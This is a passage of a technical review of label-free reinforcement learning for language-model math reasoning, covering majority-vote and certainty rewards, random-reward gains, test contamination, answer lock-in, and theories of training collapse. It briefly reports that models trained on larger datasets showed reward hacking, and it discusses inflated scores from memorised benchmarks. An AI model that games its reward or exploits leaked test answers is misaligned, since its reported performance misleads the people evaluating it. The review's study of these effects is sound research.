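A rise in accuracy under voting does not prove that the votes taught the model anything, because random rewards can raise accuracy too. In the best-known example, recounted in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with ground-truth rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models also gained from rewards for format alone and from deliberately incorrect rewards.

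One explanation is the clip in the GRPO objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so increases are never clipped. Decreases can be clipped for both tokens. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so over many updates the clip should favour outputs that were already likely. Shao and colleagues argue that for Qwen2.5-Math, this means reasoning in the style of computer code.

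The clip affects training only if it makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts. With a single update, the ratio $\rho$ is still 1, so nothing is clipped. He and colleagues made one update per batch by default, so this explanation cannot account for the early gains in their main run.

The December 2025 paper *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy and carry little information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* also covers the objection that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too. On that view, the gains depend on how strong the starting model is. OLMo-2's large gain with random tokens supports part of this objection, because the model is outside the Qwen family. But it started at 20.5%, which left a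 lot of room for improvements in format.

### Leaked test problems

A model may also improve because it has seen the test before. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that benchmark problems had leaked into the pretraining data of the Qwen2.5 models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's technical report also acknowledges that contamination is possible because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar.

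*Reasoning or Memorization?* avoids this problem by using a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, accurate rewards produced steady gains beyond what the starting model could do, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

This fits the idea that random rewards help Qwen2.5 recall answers it has stored, which is also the hypothesis in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. It does not rule out the explanation that the gains come from better answer formatting, because the model may already answer plain arithmetic problems in the right form, leaving random rewards no format problem to fix. Both explanations can also be true, with format accounting for more of the gain on GSM8K and memory for more on MATH-500.

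Leakage could inflate the results of majority voting in particular. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it in most rollouts, which makes the vote correct for reasons that won't carry over to new problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists both contamination and spurious rewards as possible sources of gains from training without labels, and says it is still unsettled when such training works.

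Shafayat's main experiment is the most exposed of the three to test contamination, because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its cleanest test is AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. That exam is less certain to be clean for the Qwen3 models that He and Zhang used, because they came out a couple of months after it. GSM8K and the AMC problems are older than all of these models, so they could have been in the training data.

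Memorised answers and better formatting can inflate the rise in scores, but they cannot explain a fall from 64% to 5%. The collapse is therefore better established than the rise.

### What a remedy should show

Most remedies are meant to keep the early gain and prevent the fall. To test this, researchers need to report the last checkpoint as well as the best one, because the best alone can mislead. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best checkpoint of the entropy run came within 2.4 points of ground-truth training on GSM8K, well ahead of voting and self-certainty, but its last checkpoint scored 2.35%, the lowest of the three. Someone without labelled problems also has no reliable way to pick the best checkpoint. When researchers pick it with labels, the labelled problems should not overlap with the test. The 5,000 MATH problems that Zhang and colleagues used to monitor training include the MATH-500 problems,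 so choosing a checkpoint by that curve would inflate the MATH-500 score.

The run also has to last longer than the baseline takes to collapse with the same model, data and settings. If plain voting would have remained stable for 1,000 steps, 300 stable steps with a remedy are little evidence that it prevents collapse. Twice the baseline's time to collapse seems a reasonable minimum, because in a shorter run a remedy that only delays collapse could appear to prevent it. If the baseline never collapses during the experiment, the comparison can show that the remedy improves accuracy but not that it prevents collapse.

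Several random seeds are necessary because the peak and timing of a collapse may vary between runs. He et al. used three seeds to check their finding that small training sets avoid collapse. All three runs on 32 problems stayed stable and all three on 512 problems collapsed, which suggests that the outcome is fairly repeatable when conditions differ this much. Two remedies usually differ much less in their results. On AMC in particular, a two-point lead in a single run could easily be noise.

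The results should cover more than one model family, and two Qwen models count as one family. Qwen2.5-Math is the worst choice as the only model tested, because it gained so much from random rewards. Researchers who use it should also train it with random rewards under the same settings and report how much more the remedy improves its scores. Using a test set newer than the model also helps show whether a gain comes from the remedy.

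Finally, pass@1 is hard to interpret without pass@k, because training can raise pass@1 just by making the model repeat more often an answer it already found occasionally. Zhang and colleagues measured both when they trained models on the unlabelled AMC problems themselves. Training with majority voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 20.97% to 51.36%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 72 to 71 out of 83. For Qwen2.5-7B, that number rose from 63 to 71, although better formatting could explain some of the gain.

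The choice of k also matters. At k = 8, voting raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 61.45% to 73.49%, but this doesn't establish that the model can solve new problems. With only eight attempts, a model can also score much higher by giving rare correct answers more often, so a small k can't separate the two.

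## Why each problem settles on one answer

For each problem, training usually settles on the answer the model was most likely to give at the start, whether or not it is right. When two answers start out about equally likely, the result can depend on chance or on how the model's parameters link one answer to another.

### How a lead grows

Take the problem whose right answer is 12 and whose most common answer is 15. Suppose the model gives 15 in 40% of rollouts, 12 in 35%, and various other answers in the remaining 25%. He and colleagues derive what training does to such shares from the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

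$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $y$ is a complete response, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the exponential equals $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response that ends in 15 and 1 for every other response. If $p$ is the majority answer's share before the round and $p'$ its share afterwards, then

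$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is about 2.72. A share of 40% means odds of 0.67, which become 1.81 after one round, or a share of 64%. If every round starts from the policy that the last one produced and runs all the way to its optimum, the shares develop like this:

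| Round | 15 (wrong) | 12 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

A lead of five points grows to 44 points in one round. If the right answer is behind, its share shrinks in the same proportion as those of the other losing answers, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account.

The gains accumulate because He and colleagues reset the reference model each round, so the KL penalty only measures movement since the previous round. Many real runs keep the starting model as the reference throughout. With $\beta = 1$, that would stop the share of the answer 15 at 64%, but at the weights people actually use, the penalty still does very little to stop a problem from settling on one answer. *DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta = 0.04$, which makes the multiplier $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and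 the optimum leaves all the other answers a combined chance of about two in 100 billion. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread, which further strengthens the pull towards one answer.

### A theorem and its assumptions

In practice, each round makes one small update and doesn't come near its optimum. He and colleagues prove that the end point is the same under two assumptions:

- The same answer wins the vote in every round.
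- Every update raises that answer's probability.

The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1. The total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically, at best by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. The proof needs a slightly stronger form of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Otherwise, the majority answer's probability could keep growing in ever smaller steps and level off below 1.

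He et al. describe the result as a deterministic policy, but the theorem shows only that the final answer becomes deterministic. Responses that reach the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, so in theory the reasoning can stay as varied as before.

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps. The leading answer to each problem never changed. Its share began at 7% to 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, reached 80% to 91% by step 20, and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%.

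This is good evidence that the loop works as described, but only a weak test of whether the majority is stable. Each vote used 1,024 rollouts, so it almost always identified the model's most probable answer. With eight rollouts, an answer with a 12.7% share (the starting share in one of the four runs) would be missing from about a third of the groups. He and colleagues consider eight rollouts reasonably stable in practice, but these four runs don't test that.

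Another of their experiments comes closer to normal conditions. They picked 32 DAPO problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong and held more than 40% of a 64-rollout vote, then trained with eight rollouts per problem. In a few early steps, one or two of the majority answers happened to be right. After 100 steps none were, and the majority-vote reward was converging. This suggests that at the usual group size, a wrong answer with a large initial share tends to win. Because the problems were selected for that large share, the experiment provides little evidence about close votes.

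### Twenty-five problems trained separately

He and colleagues also trained the same model on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, each in its own run of 100 passes with eight rollouts per step. Before and after training, they checked whether the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, was right. In 22 runs, the answer's correctness did not change and the model only became more confident. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

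These runs used the trajectory-level entropy reward, so they don't directly test the theorem about voting. For certainty rewards, He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch, which requires that more probable responses always earn higher rewards. This is not strictly true when the reward is averaged over tokens, because padding can raise the average while lowering the probability of the whole response.

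The three exceptions show that the greedy answer is an imperfect guide to what training will reinforce. On the two problems that the model started solving, the highest-reward rollout was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem it stopped solving, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. The highest-scoring rollouts are a better guide for a certainty reward, and the distribution of final answers is a better guide for a majority vote.

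### A race between two close answers

If 15 has a share of 52% and 12 has 48%, a group of eight will often put 12 ahead. Each such vote moves probability towards 12, which makes it more likely to win the next one. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often the answer that starts second ends up winning. In the simplest case, where the model could adjust each answer's score separately, the probability is approximately

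$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

The initial lead $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's. The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves this lead, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Sampling noise adds up to a roughly normal shift in the lead, and the runner-up wins if the shift toward it is larger than the initial lead. Early votes matter most because the loop amplifies any lead they create.

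With only two answers and eight rollouts, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.49, which gives these chances for the runner-up:

| Starting shares | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% and 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | under 0.01% |

Smaller steps spread the decision over more votes, so random variation averages out. The assumption of a stable majority in He's theorem is therefore safe when the lead is large or the steps are small.

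One answer takes a lasting lead well before the model locks in on it. In simulations of one question that the runner-up won 30% of the time, the last change of lead had already happened in 90% of runs long before the typical run locked in. When Hwang and colleagues continued real training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions on which an answer had reached 95% later switched to another.

### What shared parameters change

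Training can't adjust each answer's score separately, because the same model parameters produce all of them. For example, a problem might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with A starting slightly ahead of B and C far behind. C rarely wins a vote, so training lowers its score. If the scores for B and C depend on many of the same parameters, B's score falls too, and A wins more often than its initial lead would suggest. If A shares those parameters with C instead, B can be the most likely to win even though it starts second.

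Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. It has the same effect as adding a fixed number, positive or negative, to the initial lead. Unlike the noise, it does not shrink as the steps get smaller, so small steps make the outcome more predictable but do not guarantee that the initial leader wins.

Researchers can measure spillover before training by computing how much changing each answer's score moves every other score. Spillover mattered a great deal. Hwang and colleagues would have had to multiply the step size by 12 to 40 to make the simple formula above fit the results of real training.

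### Predicting the winner before training

For their main test, Hwang and colleagues selected 500 ten-option questions for each of three models from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The models answered with a single letter, without any reasoning. Each run trained a model on one question until one letter's probability reached 95%. The training used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

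Before each set of runs, they simulated the race 2,000 times per run, using the measured spillover, and stored the predictions. Afterwards, for comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the actual outcomes, using the starting model's lead, largest probability and entropy. The Brier score below is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability that the leader wins and the outcome (1 if it wins, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.25.

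| Runs | Prediction made before training | Regression fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five new settings | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two new settings | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The comparison leaves out runs whose outcome looked nearly certain in advance, so it covers only the harder cases. Beating a regression that had access to the outcomes is strong evidence for an early race. The exact probabilities are less reliable, because they were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that they are well calibrated.

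A correct answer seldom overtakes a more common wrong one by chance. On questions where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's most common answer was wrong and its second most common was correct, the correct answer won in 19% of runs with groups of four samples, 15% with groups of eight or sixteen, and 12% with groups of 32. The rate falls as groups grow because a larger sample is more likely to have a wrong majority.

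Training on many questions together made the initially leading answer less likely to win. It won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question alone. A question's own votes supplied only about 8% of the total push on its lead, and the other 63 questions supplied the rest. A question in a large batch can therefore settle on an answer for reasons that have little to do with that question.

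It isn't clear how far the numbers carry over to mathematics. A mathematical answer's share is a sum over many different chains of reasoning, and a problem can have far more than ten candidate answers. The runs also had no KL penalty and no clipping. The qualitative result, that close contests between answers are settled early and stay settled, probably carries over, because it requires only a noisy vote and a reward for agreeing with it.

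### Which problems gain and which lose

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and colleagues followed individual mathematics problems through majority-vote training. They compared the share of correct responses to each problem over the first three checkpoints with the share over the last five. Across three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, they found:

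| Outcome | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already solvable | At least 70% | At least 60% | 44.5% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | Over 20 points lower | 21.6% |
| Learned | Under 15% | At least 50% | 0.7% |

The remaining third of the problems either stayed wrong or started somewhere in the middle.

Lin and colleagues overstate what their categories can show when they conclude that the model corrupted 31 problems for each one it learned. A problem whose accuracy falls from 75% to 54% counts as degraded, although most responses to it are still right. Most of the degraded problems also come from one model. The Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct runs on MATH-500 account for about 270 of the roughly 340 degraded problems behind the 21.6%. On that benchmark, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

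Those Llama results are hard to reconcile with the same model's test scores. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, which by itself should have lowered MATH-500 accuracy by about 34 points. But Lin and colleagues report that MATH-500 accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They attribute such gains to problems the model could already solve, yet only 2.8% of the Llama problems fall into that group, and accuracy on those problems hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also shows a mismatch, though a smaller one. The test scores may come from a different checkpoint or a different way of sampling, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

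The size of the damage is therefore uncertain. It is more certain that learned problems are rare, since they made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of MATH-500 for all three models. This is expected from the theorem, because an answer that starts below 15% rarely leads the vote.

### The flip rate and the extinction window

Lin and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. Their flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a single problem, it is the share of recent steps at which the majority answer changed. If the majority answers over six steps are 15, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15, the answer changed in two of the five transitions, so the flip rate is 40%.

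A high flip rate means that a problem has not yet settled on one answer. Lin and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the early period in which the right answer can still win some votes. They measured it on problems that degraded during training or were wrong throughout. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer to these problems won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. While the flip rate was high, 41.1% of responses contained the right answer, compared with 3.3% after the rate dropped.

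Some of this decline comes from how the problems were selected, since any that started well and were chosen for ending badly must have got worse. The timing is more informative. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. The flip rate also fell before test accuracy did, so Lin and colleagues built their remedy, TTRL-Guard, around the flip rate.

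A low flip rate does not show which answer a problem has settled on. The rate is zero whether the problem has settled on 12 or on 15.

### Why the average levels off

Once the model has settled on one answer to each problem, it gets each problem right either almost always or almost never. Its average accuracy then equals the share of problems on which it settled on the right answer. If it usually settles on the answer that was most common before training, this share will be close to the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. In that case, sharpening alone can raise accuracy by at most roughly the difference between the starting model's majority-vote accuracy and the average accuracy of its single responses.

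The AIME 2024 result of Zuo and colleagues fits this well. The final accuracy of 40.2% exceeds the initial label accuracy of 37% by about one problem on the 30-problem test.

A made-up example shows how a modest gain can conceal large losses. Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 60 of them the model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 40 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If every initial leader wins, the scores change as follows:

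| | Before training | After lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 60 problems | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 40 problems | 30% | 0% |
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 54% | 60% |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) | 98% | 60% |

Accuracy rises six points and then plateaus, but the model can no longer solve 40 problems that it used to solve fairly often, even with more attempts. Pass@8 shows this loss immediately. Without it, someone would have to compare the problems one by one, because gains on other problems outweigh the loss in the accuracy curve. Cases where the model settles on an answer that wasn't its most common one at the start are equally hard to see, since a right answer lost on one problem offsets a right answer gained on another.

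Lock-in can also lower average accuracy if wrong answers are the most common on enough problems. But it cannot lower accuracy below the share of problems that settle on the right answer, so it does not explain how a model that once solved most of GSM8K ends up solving less than 5% of it. A drop that large requires training on some problems to damage the answers to others.

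## Why early updates help and long runs on many problems fail

Sharpening on each problem separately explains why accuracy levels off, but not two other effects. Early in training, models get better at problems they never trained on, even when many of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Much later, some models give the same answer to every problem, although the most likely answer initially differed from problem to problem. Both effects depend on training the same parameters on all the problems.

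### Why wrong labels can cancel out

If problems did not affect each other, training could not raise accuracy much above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Some runs do better than that. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Dylan Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of them absent from the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the 68 majority answers that had been right, only three became wrong.

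(He and colleagues report a larger gain over the initial vote, from 50.8% to 68.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 40.2% that Zuo and colleagues reported for the same model, method and test.)

GRPO builds each update by adding up one contribution from every problem in the batch. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own problem directly, and does damage mainly if its error adds up with the errors from other problems.

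Each contribution is a vector of small parameter changes. The error in it is the difference between the contribution under majority voting and the contribution under ground truth. For $B$ vectors of typical length $s$, the length of the sum depends on how well they align:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average alignment between pairs of vectors, which is close to the average cosine of the angle between them. Unrelated vectors ($\bar\rho = 0$) partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of $B$. If the vectors have a direction in common, the length of their sum grows in proportion to $B$ when the batch is large.

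Suppose 100 of 256 labels are wrong, all the vectors are equally long, and the ground-truth contributions have an alignment of 0.02. Their sum is then about 39.5 vector lengths long, while 100 unrelated errors add up to only 10. If the errors point at right angles to the ground-truth update, they turn it by 14°. A batch ten times larger makes unrelated errors nearly harmless, but it hardly helps if the errors are as well aligned as the ground-truth contributions:

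| | 256 problems, 100 wrong labels | 2,560 problems, 1,000 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | turned by 14° | turned by 5° |
| Shared errors | turned by 24° | turned by 22° |

The measured errors were nearly unrelated to one another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The ground-truth contributions had an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on problems where it was wrong. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average ground-truth update, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them.

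These comparisons leave out problems on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because ground truth gives no update there. They therefore exclude the lucky-hit groups in which no rollout was correct and the vote promotes a wrong answer. Including all 256 problems increased the part of the update that pointed away from ground truth from 43% to 75% of the ground-truth update's length. The average direction still matched ground truth, but individual updates were much noisier.

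### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and deliberately corrupted the ground-truth rewards. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In another they flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward away from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between the average corrupted update and the average ground-truth update, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means the update points away:

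| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 come from sampling error.)

Random flips shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value changes from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the original advantage multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the expected update is 40% as long. The length rule, by contrast, favours short responses on every problem, so its errors add up.

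Certainty rewards also favour one kind of response everywhere. The cosine for self-certainty was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Controlling for response length raised both to about 0.96 or 0.97, so much of the shared error on these two models concerned length.

Voting still works less well than ground truth, even when their updates match in direction. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with ground truth. Wilson and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Their runs lasted 26 steps and included no collapse, so the measurements explain only the early gains.

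### Better format and fewer transition words

Many problems can push the model in the same direction without improving its reasoning. For example, a rollout without a readable answer gets no reward under voting, so every problem in the batch can push the model towards readable answers, regardless of its label.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the early gain to better instruction following. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty and both entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, while reasoning improved only a little before getting worse. Instruction-tuned models gained little, which fits this explanation because they had less format to learn.

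Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "because". A model is often unsure of the next token around these words, so a certainty reward discourages them, along with the checks and changes of direction they introduce. The words became rarer during training, and Jin and colleagues found the same on code. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues did not test majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

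He and colleagues object to treating entropy as the cause. If uncertainty supports reasoning, models that start with higher entropy should last longer. They found the opposite in both the Qwen and Llama families, where the base model started with higher entropy than its fine-tuned counterpart and failed sooner. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine whether sharpening helps. This is a good argument against using entropy to predict how long a model will last. It is a weaker argument against the narrower claim that losing transition words harms reasoning within a run, because base and fine-tuned models differ in much more than entropy.

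Another experiment suggests that something general, such as format, does carry over between problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. They chose problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, yet the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Errors cancelling across problems cannot explain this, because each batch contained only one problem. But the model had also learned to solve these two test problems when it trained on them directly, so its answers to them were probably easy to change.

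### Small and large training sets

He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on its own. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of the DAPO problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step:

| Training problems | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
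| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

The stable runs repeated each problem most often, so repetition cannot cause this collapse. All the runs took the same number of steps, so step count cannot explain why only some collapsed. In a separate comparison of four datasets, the two largest showed clear reward hacking after one pass, but step count could be the reason, because one pass through a larger dataset takes more steps.

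The boundary between 128 and 512 problems applies to one model and one problem set. Shafayat and colleagues trained a different model on 919 old AIME problems, and the run stayed stable for about 570 steps.

To explain the difference, He and colleagues measured KL divergence from the starting model. After 600 steps, it reached 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on a large one changes it generally. The measurement supports this only weakly. A factor of two is modest, and each run's divergence was measured on its own training problems, so it does not show how much the model changed on others.

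Lock-in is a simpler explanation for part of the result. The run on 32 problems quickly reached near-unanimous votes, after which majority voting produces almost no updates. If this is why training on small sets avoids collapse, it may still collapse under certainty rewards, which keep producing updates after every rollout agrees.

Training on a small set can work even when most of the labels are wrong. In the run on 32 problems where nearly all initial majorities were wrong, the model did not collapse, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. This may be because even a wrong label can reward habits that help on other problems. Wilson and colleagues found that on problems with wrong majorities, the voting contributions still had an average cosine of 0.009, similar to the 0.007 for ground truth.

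He and colleagues also tried test-time training on 40 AMC problems, with all 40 in every batch. The majority-vote and ground-truth rewards both rose and levelled off, and accuracy improved on AMC and AIME 2024. A run on the full DAPO set with the same batch size improved at first and then got worse.

### A model with one shared parameter

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for why the number of problems matters. Each problem in the model has only two possible answers, plus and minus. Its logit $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of plus, so the probability of plus is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With three rollouts per problem and a majority-vote reward, the average push on the logit is proportional to

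$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is always towards the leading answer. It is zero when that answer's share is 50%, grows until the share reaches about 79%, and then shrinks as the problem approaches lock-in.

Ding then connects the problems through one shared parameter:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ moves every logit the same way. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a general tendency to answer 0. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each problem. With $N$ problems and step size $\eta$, the average movement of a logit is

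$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is local sharpening. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term does not shrink, because every problem trains $v$.

Suppose half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, all equally strongly, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. Now sampling noise moves every logit slightly towards plus. As long as the leading answers have probabilities below 79%, the problems leaning towards plus push harder and those leaning towards minus push less. The pushes no longer cancel, so the shared shift grows.

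Local sharpening works against the shared shift. Once the leading answers pass 79%, the push weakens as their lead grows, and the shift fades. The outcome depends on whether the shift overturns the minority before the problems reach that point. Training on more problems slows local sharpening, which gives the shift more time to grow.

Dividing the growth rate of the shift by the rate of local sharpening gives its total growth. If the initial logits are all $+a$ or $-a$, the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$ before the leading answers reach 79%, where

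$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N G, \qquad G = \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

and $F^* \approx 0.0962$ is the largest possible push. Collapse requires $\Lambda$ to exceed a critical value $\Lambda_c$, which depends on how large the first random shift is. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 G}$$

### A worked example

Take an initial confidence of $a = 0.5$, a coupling of $\lambda = 0.1$ and a critical value of $\Lambda_c = 2.6$, which Ding found by simulation. The calculation goes as follows:

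1. The leading answer starts with $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.622$.
2. The initial push is $F(0.5) = 0.622 \times 0.378 \times 0.245 = 0.0576$.
3. The growth factor is $G = \ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.514$.
4. The critical number is $N_c = 2.6/(0.01 \times 0.514) \approx 506$.

It is tempting to compare this with He and colleagues' boundary between 128 and 512 problems, but 506 is an illustration and not a fit. Nobody has measured the coupling in a language model, and the result depends on it heavily:

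| Coupling | Initial share of leading answer | Critical number, formula | Critical number, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 506 | 536 |
| 0.28 | 62% | 65 | 60 |
| 0.035 | 62% | 4,130 | 5,750 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 158 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 10,100 | 8,740 |

The critical number also depends on the optimiser. These simulations used plain gradient descent. With Adam, which is standard for language models, the critical number was about nine times higher at the same coupling.

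A mixture of easy and hard problems can also collapse. When 30% of the problems started with their answers nearly tied and the rest had a clear leading answer, the critical number was about 14,700. When every leading answer started above 79%, all of them stayed in the lead, even in much longer runs.

Training on more problems is not always harmful, because networks also generalise. If sharpening one problem also sharpens others towards their own leading answers, those other problems leave the unstable range sooner. In simulations at a coupling of 0.1, a fairly weak effect of this kind prevented collapse even with 32,768 problems.

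In Ding's simulations, larger groups of rollouts raised the critical number of problems, but He and colleagues found that language models collapsed sooner with groups of 16 and 32 than with groups of eight. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first concerns how many problems a run can handle and the second concerns how quickly it fails.

### The theory on a small Transformer

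Ding next tested the idea on small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two-layer networks received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, they were 82% to 92% accurate. Ding then trained them on majority votes over sets of 16 to 2,048 problems.

One version could not develop a shared preference. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. Any constant preference for plus therefore disappeared. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in these networks. (A reward for varied answers stopped the ordinary version from giving one constant answer, but its accuracy still fell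 to chance.)

The theory predicted individual outcomes much less well. Ding measured each starting network's couplings and initial confidence and used them to simulate its training. The simulations identified the likelier outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but they predicted a 46% chance of collapse on average, and 71% of runs collapsed. One network had a $G$ of 0.000, which should have made it safe, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

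Part of the problem is that the couplings change during training. In some networks, the protective effect of generalisation faded quickly. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory offers a plausible mechanism but no usable threshold for real runs.

### Do the errors become shared?

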